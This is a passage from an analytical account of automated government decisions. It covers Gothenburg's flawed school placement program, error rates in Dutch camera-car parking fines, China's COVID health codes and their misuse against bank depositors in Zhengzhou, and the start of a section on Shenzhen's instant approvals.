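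The administrative court of appeal refused to hear Kronblad's case, and she turned to the Supreme Administrative Court. While she waited, the auditors published their report. They found that nobody had examined the decisions before they went out, that the program used the wrong distance and that it gave too little weight to parents' wishes. Kronblad submitted the report as new evidence. The court refused permission to appeal in a standard reply without reasons. No court had examined the program or ruled that it was lawful.

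### What "organizational ignoring" means

Kronblad later studied the case with Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring of the Stockholm School of Economics. Their 2024 article, *When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms*, examines why such a simple error was so hard to correct. They attribute the difficulty to "organizational ignoring", which the Stockholm School of Economics' *Justice blind to algorithms* describes as a pattern in which public institutions keep themselves and others from seeing an algorithm's faults instead of dealing with them.

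The authority in Gothenburg began with avoidance, dismissing the warnings and choosing not to look at the results. It then turned to concealment by not telling parents that it had used a program, not releasing the code and giving the responsible politicians too little information. The researchers also describe a form of denial in the courts, which applied rules of evidence from the age of paper files as if nothing had changed.

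The Gothenburg program was easy to understand, unlike the complex algorithms that people often call black boxes. Kronblad compares it to a white box that the institutions had wrapped in black paper. The researchers separate the harm into a social injustice, the unfair distribution of school places, and a legal injustice, the lack of any way to correct it. Kronblad considers the legal injustice more serious, because some errors are inevitable when a city adopts new technology.

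The idea fits the school authority well but the courts less well. The authority received specific warnings and set them aside, while the Administrative Court heard Kronblad's argument and applied the ordinary rule that the person bringing a claim must prove it. That may be a bad rule for disputes about software, but applying it is different from refusing to look at a known problem. The study also covers only one case, so it can't show how common the pattern is, and one of the researchers was a party to that case.

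### Who should have to prove that the code is lawful?

In her 2025 chapter, Kronblad proposes that public authorities should have to prove that the programs they use are lawful. She also wants courts to be able to review code directly, so that everyone affected can get a remedy without thousands of separate appeals. She considers transparency alone insufficient because parents would still have to interpret the program themselves. In The Guardian in 2026, she compared the case with the British Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to accuse hundreds of post office operators of theft.

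The proposal would probably have changed the result in Gothenburg. The city could have settled the distance question in an afternoon by showing what the program recorded for one child near the river. Kronblad had to infer the same fact from a long list of placements. It makes sense to ask for proof from the side that can supply it more easily.

Shifting the burden of proof to the city might force it to defend its software whenever someone is unhappy with a decision. A court could limit this by first asking the claimant for some sign of a systematic error, and Kronblad's analysis of the placements would have been a good candidate. A milder reform would leave the burden with the claimant but require judges to obtain the code, the data and a few test results. Judges would need the data because even lawful code would misplace children if it had the wrong address for a school.

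Neither reform solves the problem of delay. Even if Kronblad had won in the spring of 2021, the children would already have spent most of a year at their new schools, and some of the misplaced ones would not have wanted to move again.

### Was it the officials' fault?

Tim Worstall replied to Kronblad's Guardian article in *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. He thinks the council made a silly mistake by forgetting the river, as people in any organisation might, and that the real trouble with such scandals is that officials then refuse to admit the error. "It's a problem with bureaucracy, not algos," he writes. He proposes relying less on bureaucracies and more on markets, where he says competition corrects mistakes.

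Much of the evidence supports Worstall on the cause. People chose the straight-line rule, and the software's developers were among those who warned against it. The city also commissioned an external review, and Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) lists many failings unrelated to the code. Managers changed their instructions during the work, so staff did not treat all cases alike. The authority had no proper case-handling system, and its staff disagreed about how far they could consider a child's special circumstances. Kronblad herself stresses that the technology was simple and involved no artificial intelligence, so she and Worstall disagree less than their titles suggest.

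The same officials would probably have done less damage with their old spreadsheets. A clerk who placed children from Majorna one at a time would have had many chances to notice that the children couldn't walk across the water. The program applied the mistake to the whole city at once, and the officials trusted it enough to skip the check. Using it also left parents with nobody who could explain a placement. Worstall is right that the software was not sufficient to cause the harm, since competent officials could have used it safely, but automation made these officials' incompetence more damaging and harder to prove.

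His market solution doesn't deal with the legal problem either. When a popular public school is full, someone has to decide which children get in, and a family that suspects an unlawful rule needs a way to prove it.

The authority did not check the roughly 1,400 placements that matched none of the parents' wishes, though at ten minutes each this would have taken one official only about six weeks, or a small team several days. Reviewers would have needed a map, because the program's figure of 1.5 km made Alva's placement look right.

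The authority had some reason to fear letting staff alter placements. The external review found that parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on individual caseworkers, although no child in the cases it sampled had wrongly gained a place that way. It would be safer to let reviewers stop the entire run and have the distance rule corrected, but not move a particular child whose parents had called.

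## Dutch cities: parking fines from camera cars

In Dutch cities that enforce paid parking with camera cars, the car picks out vehicles whose drivers seem not to have paid. Unlike in Gothenburg, where the city sent out school placements without anyone looking at them individually, a person examines each case before the city imposes a fine. Despite this review, probably more than one in ten of these fines are wrong.

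Most of the evidence comes from *Inzet van scanauto’s voor parkeerhandhaving*, a study that the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published in April 2026. The Authority approached ten municipalities in late 2024. Nine used camera cars and answered its questions, and it does not name them. It also spoke with suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group. The study did not investigate whether any city had broken the law.

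### Why cities use the cars

Utrecht introduced a camera car in 2009 and Amsterdam in 2012, and at least 40 municipalities now have them. The cars became practical once drivers started paying by entering their number plate in an app instead of putting a ticket behind the windscreen. One supplier told the Authority that a single car can check 1,200 parked vehicles an hour.

Cities charge for parking partly to keep visitors' cars out of crowded streets, and this works only if people pay. Drivers are more likely to pay if they expect a check. Cities therefore judge their enforcement largely by the share of parked cars whose drivers have paid.

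Many drivers suspect that the real purpose is money. Legally, the fine is an additional tax assessment made up of the unpaid parking tax and a charge for enforcement costs. At the time of the study, the charge was capped at €78.80, and a city may not collect more from these charges than it spends on enforcement. However, a city does collect more ordinary parking tax if it gets more drivers to pay. When a member of parliament asked how income from fines had changed since the cars arrived, the interior minister, Heerma (2026), replied in *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder* that he had no such figures.

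Cities can also use camera cars for other tasks, since the cars already drive through every street. In September 2025 Rotterdam began a trial using its cars to detect vehicles parked on the pavement, which is a traffic offence and not a tax matter. Another city wanted to find broken street lights, but the cameras would have had to point upwards and might have filmed people in their flats. The Authority wants cities to reassess the risks each time they add a task.

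### From the route to the fine

The first step is planning the camera cars' routes, which some cities do by hand and others with software that spreads the cars over the neighbourhoods. In every city surveyed, the enforcement team settles the exact route. The cars go more often to places where few people pay for parking, such as busy shopping streets. The Authority warns that this could lead to uneven checks and indirect discrimination. In theory the pattern corrects itself, because drivers in those streets start paying and the city can then check the streets less often. Suppliers also set a minimum number of checks for each district so that the software has recent figures from everywhere.

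The cameras photograph parked vehicles and their surroundings. The driver turns them on and off with paddles on the steering wheel to avoid recording oncoming traffic. Software reads the number plates and blurs passers-by. A program in the car then looks up each plate in the National Parking Register, a database of permits and parking payments that the national vehicle authority runs. If the program finds a valid right to park, it deletes the photos and the data; otherwise, it sends the plate number and the photos to the city or its parking contractor.

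The software alone can therefore decide only that a driver gets no fine. In all nine municipalities, a person looked at the case and clicked a button to confirm every fine, so these fines are not automated decisions in the sense used here. Dutch speeding fines, by contrast, are sent out by a national computer without prior human review.

The driver then receives notice of the fine by post or digital mail and can object. In six of the nine municipalities, contractors carried out the parking checks, collected the money and handled objections. The decision legally remains the city's, but the company that issued the fine may be the one that answers the driver's objection.

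### What the reviewer can see

Four municipalities told the Authority that their review is fully remote. Enforcement officers sit in a closed office and look at several photos and the plate number. Their screens often also show the colour and model registered to that plate, and its history of parking and fines. The officers then decide whether to issue a fine.

In three municipalities, an officer who is unsure about the photos sends a colleague to the car. The remaining two always send someone, who checks the register again and decides on the spot. These counts are approximate, because an annex to the study lists five fully remote municipalities and four that send an officer when the photos are unclear.

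The employers set no time limit for remote reviewers, but the Authority cites a report by AT5, Amsterdam's local broadcaster, that they judge dozens of images a minute. Even at two dozen a minute, reviewers would have only 2.5 seconds per image. That may be enough to notice that the vehicle in the photo doesn't match the plate, but it is hardly enough to search the windscreen for a card or consider whether the driver is loading or unloading nearby.

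More time would help reviewers only up to a point, because photos can miss things that an officer on foot would see. The officer can walk round the car and see that somebody is unloading it or waiting for a passenger, or that the plate is dented. If the system misreads a plate, someone can be fined for parking on a street where their car has never been, unless the reviewer notices that the car in the photo is the wrong colour or model.

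Remote reviewers have the authority to reject a fine, but they may lack the facts that would lead them to do so, so even a conscientious reviewer can end up doing a nominal review. Automation bias makes this worse, because the plate readings are nearly always right and reviewers can easily conclude that the fines are too.

People with a disabled parking card are especially likely to be wrongly fined. The card is paper and belongs to a person, not a car, so the register doesn't automatically show it and the photos may not either. The rules for card holders also vary from city to city. According to Gemeente.nu's *Minister ziet geen aanleiding voor landelijke uniformering gehandicaptenparkeerkaart* (2026), the responsible minister accepted that the differences can be confusing and sometimes burdensome, but saw no reason for national rules. Since 2024, card holders have been able to link their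 card to up to three number plates in an app called Parken Plus. To use it, they need a digital identity and either digital skills or someone to help them.

The Authority recommends sending officers to the car more often. This would probably prevent some mistakes, but the study has no separate error rates for remote, mixed and on-site review, so it can't show how many. A city could find out fairly cheaply by sending officers to a random sample of cars that its remote reviewers were about to fine.

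New York had a similar problem in 2024 with bus-mounted cameras that detect vehicles blocking bus lanes and bus stops. The city mistakenly sent out several thousand tickets, hundreds of them to people who had parked legally. There too, the system included a review by city staff before a ticket went out. When a car is parked legally, the ticket is wrong even if the camera reads the plate correctly, because the dispute is about whether the car was allowed to stand there.

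### How many fines are wrong?

The Authority estimates that Dutch camera cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to 3 to 5 million fines. Drivers object to 500,000 to 750,000 of them and win in 300,000 to 450,000 cases.

Nobody has counted these fines nationally, and Heerma wrote that he did not know which municipalities used the cars. The Authority estimated the national total from the roughly 1.2 million fines that the municipalities in its study imposed in 2024. It scaled this number up by population to the 40 largest municipalities, assuming that they are mostly the ones with camera cars, and allowed a margin of about 20 per cent. It took the number of scans from public sources.

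Scaling by population is a rough method, since some cities fine far more than others. Two of the country's four largest cities issued 55 and 80 fines per 100 inhabitants in a year, while five medium-sized cities issued between 5 and about 40. If the largest cities make up a larger share of the sample than of the 40, the estimated national total is too high.

The Authority estimates that over 10 per cent of fines are wrong, because cities cancel about 10 per cent of all fines after an objection and some people pay a wrong fine without objecting. This is reasonable, but 10 per cent is not a strict minimum. For some municipalities, the cancelled fines include ones that officials annulled because of other circumstances, perhaps out of leniency towards a driver who had made an honest mistake.

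The press mostly reported the round number, as in DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026). That headline attributes the errors to the technology alone, but a person had approved every one of those fines in the cities studied.

The averages from the nine municipalities make the problem easier to see. For every 1,000 scans, they imposed 11 fines. Drivers objected to 2 of these and won 1 case. The Authority then supposes that 1 more fine was wrong but that the driver never objected. If the cars also catch everyone who deserves a fine, the 1,000 scans divide as follows:

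| | Driver deserves no fine | Driver deserves a fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fined | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Not fined | 989 | 0 | 989 |
| Total | 991 | 9 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent drivers who get a fine, which is 2 out of 991, or 0.2 per cent. A city that looks only at this number will think its system is almost perfect. The false discovery rate is the share of all fines that are wrong, which is 2 out of 11, or 18 per cent. The two rates differ so much because nearly everybody has paid, so even a tiny fraction of innocent drivers is large compared with the small group who deserve a fine.

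The study gives a false discovery rate of 15 per cent, not 18. The difference seems to come from rounding. Elsewhere the study gives a ratio of one fine for every 75 scans, or about 13 per 1,000, and 2 wrong fines out of 13 is 15 per cent. Nationally, 0.2 per cent of 370 million scans is about 750,000 wrong fines a year.

The one uncontested fine in the example is an assumption, and it matters more than the choice between 15 and 18 per cent. The rate falls to 9 per cent without it and rises to 27 per cent with two such fines. Counting objections can't show how many such fines there are, because the people who received them didn't object. The Authority points out that a city would have to examine a sample of uncontested fines afterwards.

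The Authority wants cities to minimise the false discovery rate. It is a much better measure than the false positive rate of how far to trust a fine, but it also depends on how many drivers pay. Suppose the cars work as intended, more drivers pay, and the number who deserve a fine drops from 9 to 4 per 1,000. The cars would still produce about 2 wrong fines, now out of 6, so the false discovery rate would jump to 33 per cent even though no more innocent drivers were fined. A city should therefore also track the number of wrong fines.

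None of these figures shows that reviewers with camera cars make a larger share of mistakes than officers on foot did. The Authority states that its data are too incomplete for this comparison, so they can't support its conclusion that the cars have sharply increased the share of wrong fines. It is much safer to say that the number of wrong fines has risen, since the cars check many more vehicles.

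Apeldoorn started using a camera car in February 2026. By July it had issued many more parking fines than before and withdrawn a considerable share of them, according to Drimble's *Scanauto zorgt voor veel meer parkeerboetes in Apeldoorn* (2026). Some had been wrong and others had been issued too early.

### How one mistake leads to several fines

A driver who got a paper ticket under the windscreen wiper knew about it the same day. Camera cars check parking faster, but notice of a fine often takes days to arrive, and the car may drive through the same street every day in the meantime. A driver can therefore collect several fines for one mistake before learning of the first.

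Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026) reports a court ruling on one such case in Zwolle. A man with two cars and a resident's permit got an €81 fine on 25 September 2025 and another the next day. According to the headline, a permit holder must activate the right number plate himself. The mistake may have been his, but he could hardly have known about the first fine in time to avoid the second.

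In one case from the Authority's study, the city failed to properly store a new number plate that a resident had reported. The resident got nine wrong fines in a short time and a wheel clamp. In such cases, drivers themselves have to object to every fine.

Drivers may have to pay before anyone has looked at their objection. The nine surveyed municipalities gave drivers 14 to 30 days to pay, and in January 2025 seven of them did not suspend payment during an objection. Some have since changed this. By comparison, people have eight weeks to pay a Dutch traffic fine.

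The difference arises because a parking fine is legally a tax assessment, so the minimum payment period is the 14 days set by a 1990 tax collection law. The government had proposed ten days. When parliament discussed the bill in 1989, such assessments were expected to arise mainly or only in business, and nobody was considering camera cars that could check 1,200 cars an hour. Even so, some members found ten days very short for somebody who disagreed with an assessment and had to write a reasoned objection.

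One of the largest cities demands payment within 14 days and may clamp a car whose owner has more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay all of them, plus €158 for removing the clamp, and cannot pay in instalments. Otherwise the city tows the car, which costs €461. The Authority calculates that a driver who gets five fines in one day could in theory owe about €1,000 within three weeks. Five fines of €78.80, the clamp and the tow add up to €1,013, but the city's rule requires a sixth unpaid fine before clamping, which would raise the total to nearly €1,100.

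Digital mail makes it easier to miss a fine. Since 2014, people in the Netherlands have been able to opt for government letters through an online mailbox, MijnOverheid, and some cities send parking fines only there to people who do. The broadcaster NOS reported in August 2025 that people who get their fines only digitally are twice as likely to need a payment reminder. The National Ombudsman wants cities to always send these fines on paper.

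When a member of parliament asked about compensation, Heerma answered that a city cancels a wrong fine after a successful objection or appeal and refunds any money already paid. This covers the fine itself, if the driver noticed it and objected. It is less help to someone who had to borrow the money or go without a car while waiting for a decision on the objection.

### What cities could change

The most direct way to stop fines from piling up is a circuit breaker, an automatic limit that interrupts the process when something looks wrong. Five of the nine municipalities had one. The limits ranged from one fine a day to five, and one large city stopped after three fines in two weeks and investigated. Another municipality relied on drivers to get in touch if they had a problem.

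The Authority considers the loosest limits almost useless. With a limit of five a day, a driver could get fifteen fines in less than three days, all payable within two weeks. It suggests that a city first decide how much total harm a driver may suffer before somebody steps in, and set the limit accordingly. It prefers systems that alert staff at the third fine so that they can contact the driver. If a resident with a permit gets three fines in a week, the cause is quite possibly a data error, which a phone call could resolve before the next scan.

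Other remedies address the mistakes themselves. Some contractors can do a "night run", in which the software checks the parking register again at night in case a payment was missing only because a computer system was down. Reviewers can also get more information, such as the colour and make of the car, and training in when to doubt the software. The Authority recommends that cities consider suspending payment during a driver's objection or giving drivers more time to pay.

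The letters could also be more useful. When the Authority asked, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the camera car in the fine, and only one told drivers they could see the photos if they objected. A driver who believes the software misread a dented plate needs those photos more than a general explanation of the algorithm.

Cities also need to notice their own mistakes. Some errors recurred for several years even though people kept objecting, and only one municipality reported both an internal and an external audit. The study's sample list of what a parking contractor might have to report to a city covers the car's average speed, the number of scans per hour and the number of follow-ups per fine. It leaves out wrong fines and successful objections, so a contractor could do well on every item even if the false discovery rate doubled.

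The national government has left these choices to the cities. The member of parliament asked Heerma whether so many mistakes called for a compulsory human check beforehand. He replied that the municipalities in the study already had one, so human review is no guarantee against mistakes. He declined to reprimand municipalities because parking enforcement is their own responsibility. He is right about the mistakes, but they show only the limits of the kind of check these cities use. A rule could require an officer to visit the car, or require enough information to judge whether an exception applies, and the study gives no reason to think that such a rule would be pointless.

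The Authority has put more pressure on cities over the national algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use. In December 2024, it wrote to the municipalities in its study about their camera cars. A year later, more than half still had not registered them, so the Authority called on all municipalities with such cars to register them quickly and announced that it would check every one on 1 July 2026.

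Several cities had entries by then. The Authority had found none for Purmerend, but the city's entry, Algorithm Register's *Parking control*, dates from 30 March 2026 at the latest. Deventer registered its car in June, the month it started using it. Algorithm Register's *License plate camera enforcement scan car parking* states that officers inspect a vehicle in person before the city decides on a fine. Purmerend lists its car among the "impactful" algorithms, where the Authority thinks such systems belong, but Deventer lists its car under "other algorithms", as does Apeldoorn in Algorithm Register's *Scan car*.

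Almost four months after the check, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported that entries in the register were incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot. The article covers municipal algorithms in general, so it doesn't show how many cities with camera cars had registered them by July. But the warning about suppliers is relevant to parking, since all nine municipalities in the Authority's study had outsourced at least the IT.

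## Hangzhou and Zhengzhou: phone codes that decided who could enter

In February 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou began giving residents a green, yellow or red code on their phones. People with a red code were barred from the subway, restaurants and shopping malls for at least 14 days. Software assigned the colour, and guards at the entrances enforced it. A Dutch driver who gets a parking fine receives a notice and can object to it, but people in Hangzhou were notified only by the colour on their screens, and many never learned the reason for it.

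### How a phone got its colour

China had kept much of its population at home after the outbreak, but by early February many people had to travel back to work from the New Year holiday. Cong (2021), in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*, writes that Hangzhou's government asked the technology company Alibaba for a health code program on 6 February and that it went live within four days. Yang and Su (2020), in *Public Voice via Social Media*, date the citywide launch to 11 February. The code ran inside Alipay, a widely used payment app, so few people had to install anything.

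Residents entered their name, national ID number, address, any symptoms and their travels over the past 14 days. The program combined these answers with data from sources such as transport operators, phone companies and hospitals. A yellow code meant seven days of quarantine, and a red code meant fourteen. People with either code had to report good health in the app every day, and their code turned green after seven or fourteen reports in a row.

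Neither the city nor the company explained in detail how the program chose a colour. The Irish Times' *Coronavirus*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites an official web page that listed contact with an infected person, a visit to a badly affected area and reported symptoms as possible reasons for a yellow or red code. It doesn't specify how much contact was enough, or whether the program applied written rules, calculated a risk score or both.

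Some cities later published clearer rules. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022), the city gave a red code to people who tested positive, their contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and arrivals from high-risk regions. Anyone who missed the city's mass testing got a yellow code, so by then the colour also punished people for not cooperating.

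*Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19* reports that all 31 of China's provincial-level regions had adopted the codes within 39 days, and *COVID-19 and Health Code* counts more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users. Most cities ran their own version, so one woman who visited four cities in April 2020 had to register four times. She eventually lost patience and typed in random answers.

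### At the gate

She was one of 38 people interviewed for *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021), which describes how the codes worked in daily life. People showed their phone to an inspector at the entrance to a housing compound, office or supermarket. The inspector let in those with green codes, stopped everyone else and reported them to the disease control department. At some entrances, people first had to scan a QR code for that location, which recorded the visit and brought up their current colour.

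Enforcing the codes took a lot of human work. Many older neighbourhoods had no gate, so one community worker put up iron fences around hers and then had to deal with neighbours who climbed over them. Inspectors also made exceptions. Some supermarkets didn't check codes because they wanted customers, and at one Shanghai compound anyone who spoke the local dialect could walk straight in. The New York Times reported that a man driving to Hangzhou with a red code was turned back at two motorway exits and allowed through at a third.

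An inspector at the gate could therefore ignore a colour but couldn't change it, usually had no way of knowing what had caused it, and so enforced the decision without reviewing it.

People without a working smartphone had no colour to show. Some neighbourhood offices gave elderly residents a paper certificate instead, but one grandmother could use hers only to leave her compound, not to enter the subway. The system also failed for everyone at times. *Health pass app has momentary failure* (Ma Zhenhuan, 2020) reports that an outage in Hangzhou on 6 May 2020 caused congestion at subway and bus stations during the morning rush.

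### A ruling that looked like a certificate

Chinese cities didn't describe the colour as a decision. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市新冠肺炎疫情防控健康码管理与服务暂行办法* (2021), the city's rules on health codes, defines the code as an electronic credential, generated automatically through data analysis, that shows a person's state of health. On this description, the code is just a reading, like a thermometer's. Cong also points out that people had no clear legal duty to use the code, although they could hardly buy groceries or take a bus without it.

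But a red code determined what a particular person could do for two weeks, and public authorities had set those consequences. That makes it an administrative decision in the sense used here, and an automated one whenever no official had looked at the case first. Trelleborg and Gothenburg called their programs support for officials' decisions. The word "credential" goes further by suggesting there was no decision at all.

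People who got a red code received neither a reason nor instructions for objecting, whereas Nora, the invented applicant who lost her heating allowance, got a letter with both. In *How big data is dividing the public in China’s coronavirus fight*, Zhou interviewed Matt Ma, a lawyer specialising in data rules, whose code turned red although he had been nowhere near the centre of the outbreak. Ma argued that the system could break Chinese law if machines banned people from travelling and gave them no chance to appeal.

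Shanghai eventually offered something closer to an ordinary appeals process. According to City News Service's *What to do about a wrongly colored health code?* (2022), residents could look up the reason for their colour in an app and appeal there or by phone, with supporting documents. The article appeared on 27 November 2022, ten days before China ended most health code checks.

### Why no official looked first

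The strongest reason for assigning colours automatically was the number of people involved. Zhou reports that 7.6 million Hangzhou residents had a code by 17 February, six days after the citywide launch. Spending five minutes checking each person would have taken about 13,000 officials working full time for those six days. The colours also had to change whenever someone travelled or a new infection was found, and an infected person could pass on the virus while waiting for an official to review their case.

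The manual checks that the codes replaced did not involve careful individual review either. Neighbourhood workers went door to door, collected information by hand and issued paper passes, which led to errors and risked spreading the virus. Cong describes residential districts that expelled travellers from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, and villagers who dug up roads to keep outsiders away. A green code could protect people from such exclusion. Yang and Su quote an online comment by a person from Hubei who had been kept out of a market for 20 days, despite not having gone home, and finally got in by showing the code.

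The protection was unreliable because local officials could demand more than a green code. A journalist in Liu's study spent a month in quarantine near Wuhan, and his code turned green. The local government told him the colour came from "big data" and made him stay at home for another two weeks.

The number of infections the codes prevented is much harder to determine. Cong found no assessment before the rollout and no study of effectiveness afterwards, and thought it would be difficult to separate the codes' effect from that of the other restrictions.

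The argument from scale also justifies automatic green codes better than unchecked red ones. About 335,000 people in Hangzhou had a red code on 17 February. At ten minutes each, a thousand officials could have examined every case in about a week. The city could have imposed the red codes immediately and checked them over the following days without waiting for complaints. It seems to have done some of this, since an official said on 16 February that the government had sent workers to verify data.

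### Getting a wrong code corrected

The authorities admitted that "some" codes were wrong but didn't say how many, and the number is hard to estimate even in principle. Most people with red codes were probably healthy, since Hangzhou alone had over four times as many red codes as the roughly 75,000 infections reported in all of China at the time. That doesn't make their codes wrong, because the purpose was to isolate anyone who might have caught the virus. So even someone who stayed healthy for two weeks couldn't prove that the program had made a mistake, whereas a driver can dispute a parking fine by showing that the car was parked legally.

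On 12 February officials took a man off a plane to Hangzhou because of his red code. He had shared a flight with a coronavirus patient on 15 January, four weeks earlier, and had never developed symptoms. The police changed his code to green by hand two days later. Other people reported that their code turned red after they ticked "stuffy nose" or "fatigue" on the form. A law student with a chronic cough told Liu that she had lied about it, a sensible choice for her that made the data less accurate.

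When Matt Ma called a government helpline, he got only an automated reply. His code later turned green without explanation. A student in Tianjin reached a person, but that person didn't know what was wrong and could only file an appeal. The student waited at home, afraid that his neighbours would see the police at his door, until his code turned green at two in the morning.

*Red, Yellow, Green* (Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the correction process, drawing on what two of the researchers experienced in 2022. Han Tao took the two tests that the city of Changsha required of new arrivals, but her code still turned yellow on the fifth day. The helpline told her to take a third test, because the complaint form had three slots for results and staff couldn't process it with two. She took the third test, but the code stayed yellow until she phoned again and someone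 changed it manually.

Her friend Sherry got a yellow code a few hours before her train home. Her first call to the helpline cut off after ten minutes. A worker at the neighbourhood office shouted at her for calling during the midday rest. Sherry then waited another 30 minutes for the helpline before someone confirmed she was leaving that day and turned her code green.

Another friend, Jing, was given a yellow code for supposedly being near an infected person at a quarantine hotel she had never visited. She waited 50 minutes for the helpline, which sent her to the district disease control centre, which sent her to the neighbourhood office. A worker there conceded that the code might be a mistake but said that many departments could impose a yellow code and hers could not cancel one. The worker was allowed to forward only urgent complaints, from people with a ticket out of the city. The next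 day she agreed to try anyway, and the code turned green within seconds.

These few accounts can't show how long a correction usually took, but they do show that officials who could change a colour did so for reasons that had little to do with infection. Sherry's train ticket had no bearing on whether she was contagious, and a few seconds was too short for anyone to have investigated Jing's case.

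People also wondered whether officials were turning codes yellow or red on purpose. In Shenzhen, Hailing Zhao got a negative test result at about two in the morning and a yellow code at about four. Many of her neighbours had yellow codes too, and a testing worker guessed that the district government didn't want anyone to go out. Nobody confirmed this, but officials in Zhengzhou had misused the codes in a more serious way four months earlier.

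### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Tens of billions of yuan were at stake, and in late May hundreds of depositors protested outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. When more depositors travelled there in June, their codes turned red as they scanned in at the main railway station.

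Chang and Luo (2022) spoke to several depositors who had left home with green codes for *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*. Henan had no official risk areas at the time. Two said they were taken to a local school, where police told them to go home. Other depositors scanned pictures of Zhengzhou's entrance codes while elsewhere in China, and their codes turned red as well. An employee of the city's hotline blamed a database error.

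The story caused outrage, including in state media. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, warned that using the codes for other purposes would damage public support for them. Zhengzhou's discipline authorities opened an inquiry on 17 June and announced the results five days later.

Investigators found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022), had scanned Zhengzhou codes that other people sent them. If depositors' codes turned red only when they scanned, as these accounts suggest, the officials may have targeted many more people than the inquiry counted.

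China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that Feng Xianbin, who headed a department of the city's epidemic command centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, made the decision without authorisation. Two other officials and a manager at the city's data company carried it out. Feng lost his posts in the Communist Party and the government. Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits.

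Many depositors found the report unconvincing, and it didn't explain how the officials had obtained a list of the banks' customers. One woman told Sixth Tone (*Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*) that the codes of four relatives registered at her address had turned red along with hers. A lawyer noted that the punishments were internal to the Party and left open whether anyone would face legal consequences.

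About two weeks later it happened again. Nine depositors from different provinces told Sixth Tone that their codes had turned red although they hadn't left home (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022). Around 400 depositors had planned to gather in Zhengzhou that day. The city's data bureau blamed a system upgrade and said it had fixed the problem by eight in the morning. One woman's code turned green at about that time, minutes after she phoned the hotline, so either the fix or her call could explain the change. But an ordinary fault should also have affected people with no money in these banks. Perhaps the upgrade restored the list from June, which would mean that nobody had deleted it.

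### Who should be able to change a colour?

The depositors' codes would probably have stayed green if the officials had left the software alone. The Zhengzhou case is therefore a good argument against letting officials alter individual results, and it supports the fear in Gothenburg that staff might change particular school placements under pressure. But Sherry and the man on the plane needed an official with this power, and a system that nobody could override would have left them stuck.

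Automation still made the abuse easier. To keep 1,317 people out without the codes, officials would have had to give guards all over the city a list of names, and some guards would have asked questions or talked. The codes let five people block all the depositors. A guard who stopped one saw the same red code that an infected person would have, and could believe he was protecting public health.

A city could make it easy for staff to turn a red code green and much harder to do the reverse. Changing a code to red by hand could require a second person's approval and a specific health reason, which the holder would see. In Zhengzhou, the officials would then have had to invent an infected contact for every depositor, and each depositor could have checked the claim. However, easy corrections might let people with connections get a green code while infected.

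Such rules work only if someone enforces them. Henan already had regulations on changing a code's colour, and one of the officials who broke them was responsible for managing the codes. The abuse stopped because depositors compared their experiences and journalists reported them. One depositor's code turned green on the day of the intensive media coverage, before the inquiry had begun.

### Hangzhou's plan for a permanent score

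In May 2020, with the epidemic in China largely under control, Hangzhou's health commission proposed a permanent version of the code. Sixth Tone's *City’s Plan for Permanent ‘Health Codes’ Sparks Online Backlash* describes a system that would give residents a colour and a score out of 100, based on medical records, check-ups and habits. In a mock-up reported by KrASIA's *The Chinese city that introduced health codes wants to track drinking*, a resident gained five points for walking 15,000 steps and lost three for smoking five cigarettes. A score of 88 gave a turquoise code and a place in a citywide ranking. The plan would also have ranked companies and neighbourhoods.

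In an online poll, 86 per cent of about 6,600 people voted against Hangzhou's proposed health score. The voters weren't a representative sample, but their objections were reasonable. Someone's smoking habit doesn't endanger strangers on the subway as an infection does, and no emergency required a quick response. One critic imagined an employer rejecting an applicant whose score suggested that he couldn't handle overtime. A score doesn't decide anything by itself, but the colours of the first health codes had quickly become a condition for entering buildings. The city backed down and said the proposal was only a design idea.

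On 7 December 2022 the national government ended health code checks in most public places, with exceptions such as hospitals, nursing homes and schools. The apps had other uses by then. Hangzhou had linked its code to residents' health and social security cards within weeks of the launch, and Shanghai's code had also served as a health insurance card since July 2020. Some cities kept their apps for services like these after the checks ended.

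## Shenzhen, American solar permits and Abu Dhabi: approvals without an official

In 2018 Shenzhen, in southern China, began letting software approve some applications within seconds. The software mostly gives people things they want, such as a business licence or the right to settle in the city, whereas Hangzhou's health codes kept people out of places. Many American cities now issue rooftop solar permits in a similar way, and Abu Dhabi has automated licence renewals. Mistakes in such systems look less serious than a wrong fine or a wrong red code, but they can go unnoticed for longer because someone who wrongly gets a permit has no reason to complain.

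### Shenzhen's approvals in seconds

The Chinese name for the scheme, *miaopi*, means approval in seconds. In *Digital tech powers Shenzhen growth* (Chai and Pei, 2020), an official at the city's data bureau described it as completely automatic, with no human intervention. One applicant told China Daily that a licence was ready to download after two minutes. The city reported that about 95 per cent of licensing applications were made online, but this figure doesn't measure how many were decided by software, because an official may still read an online application.

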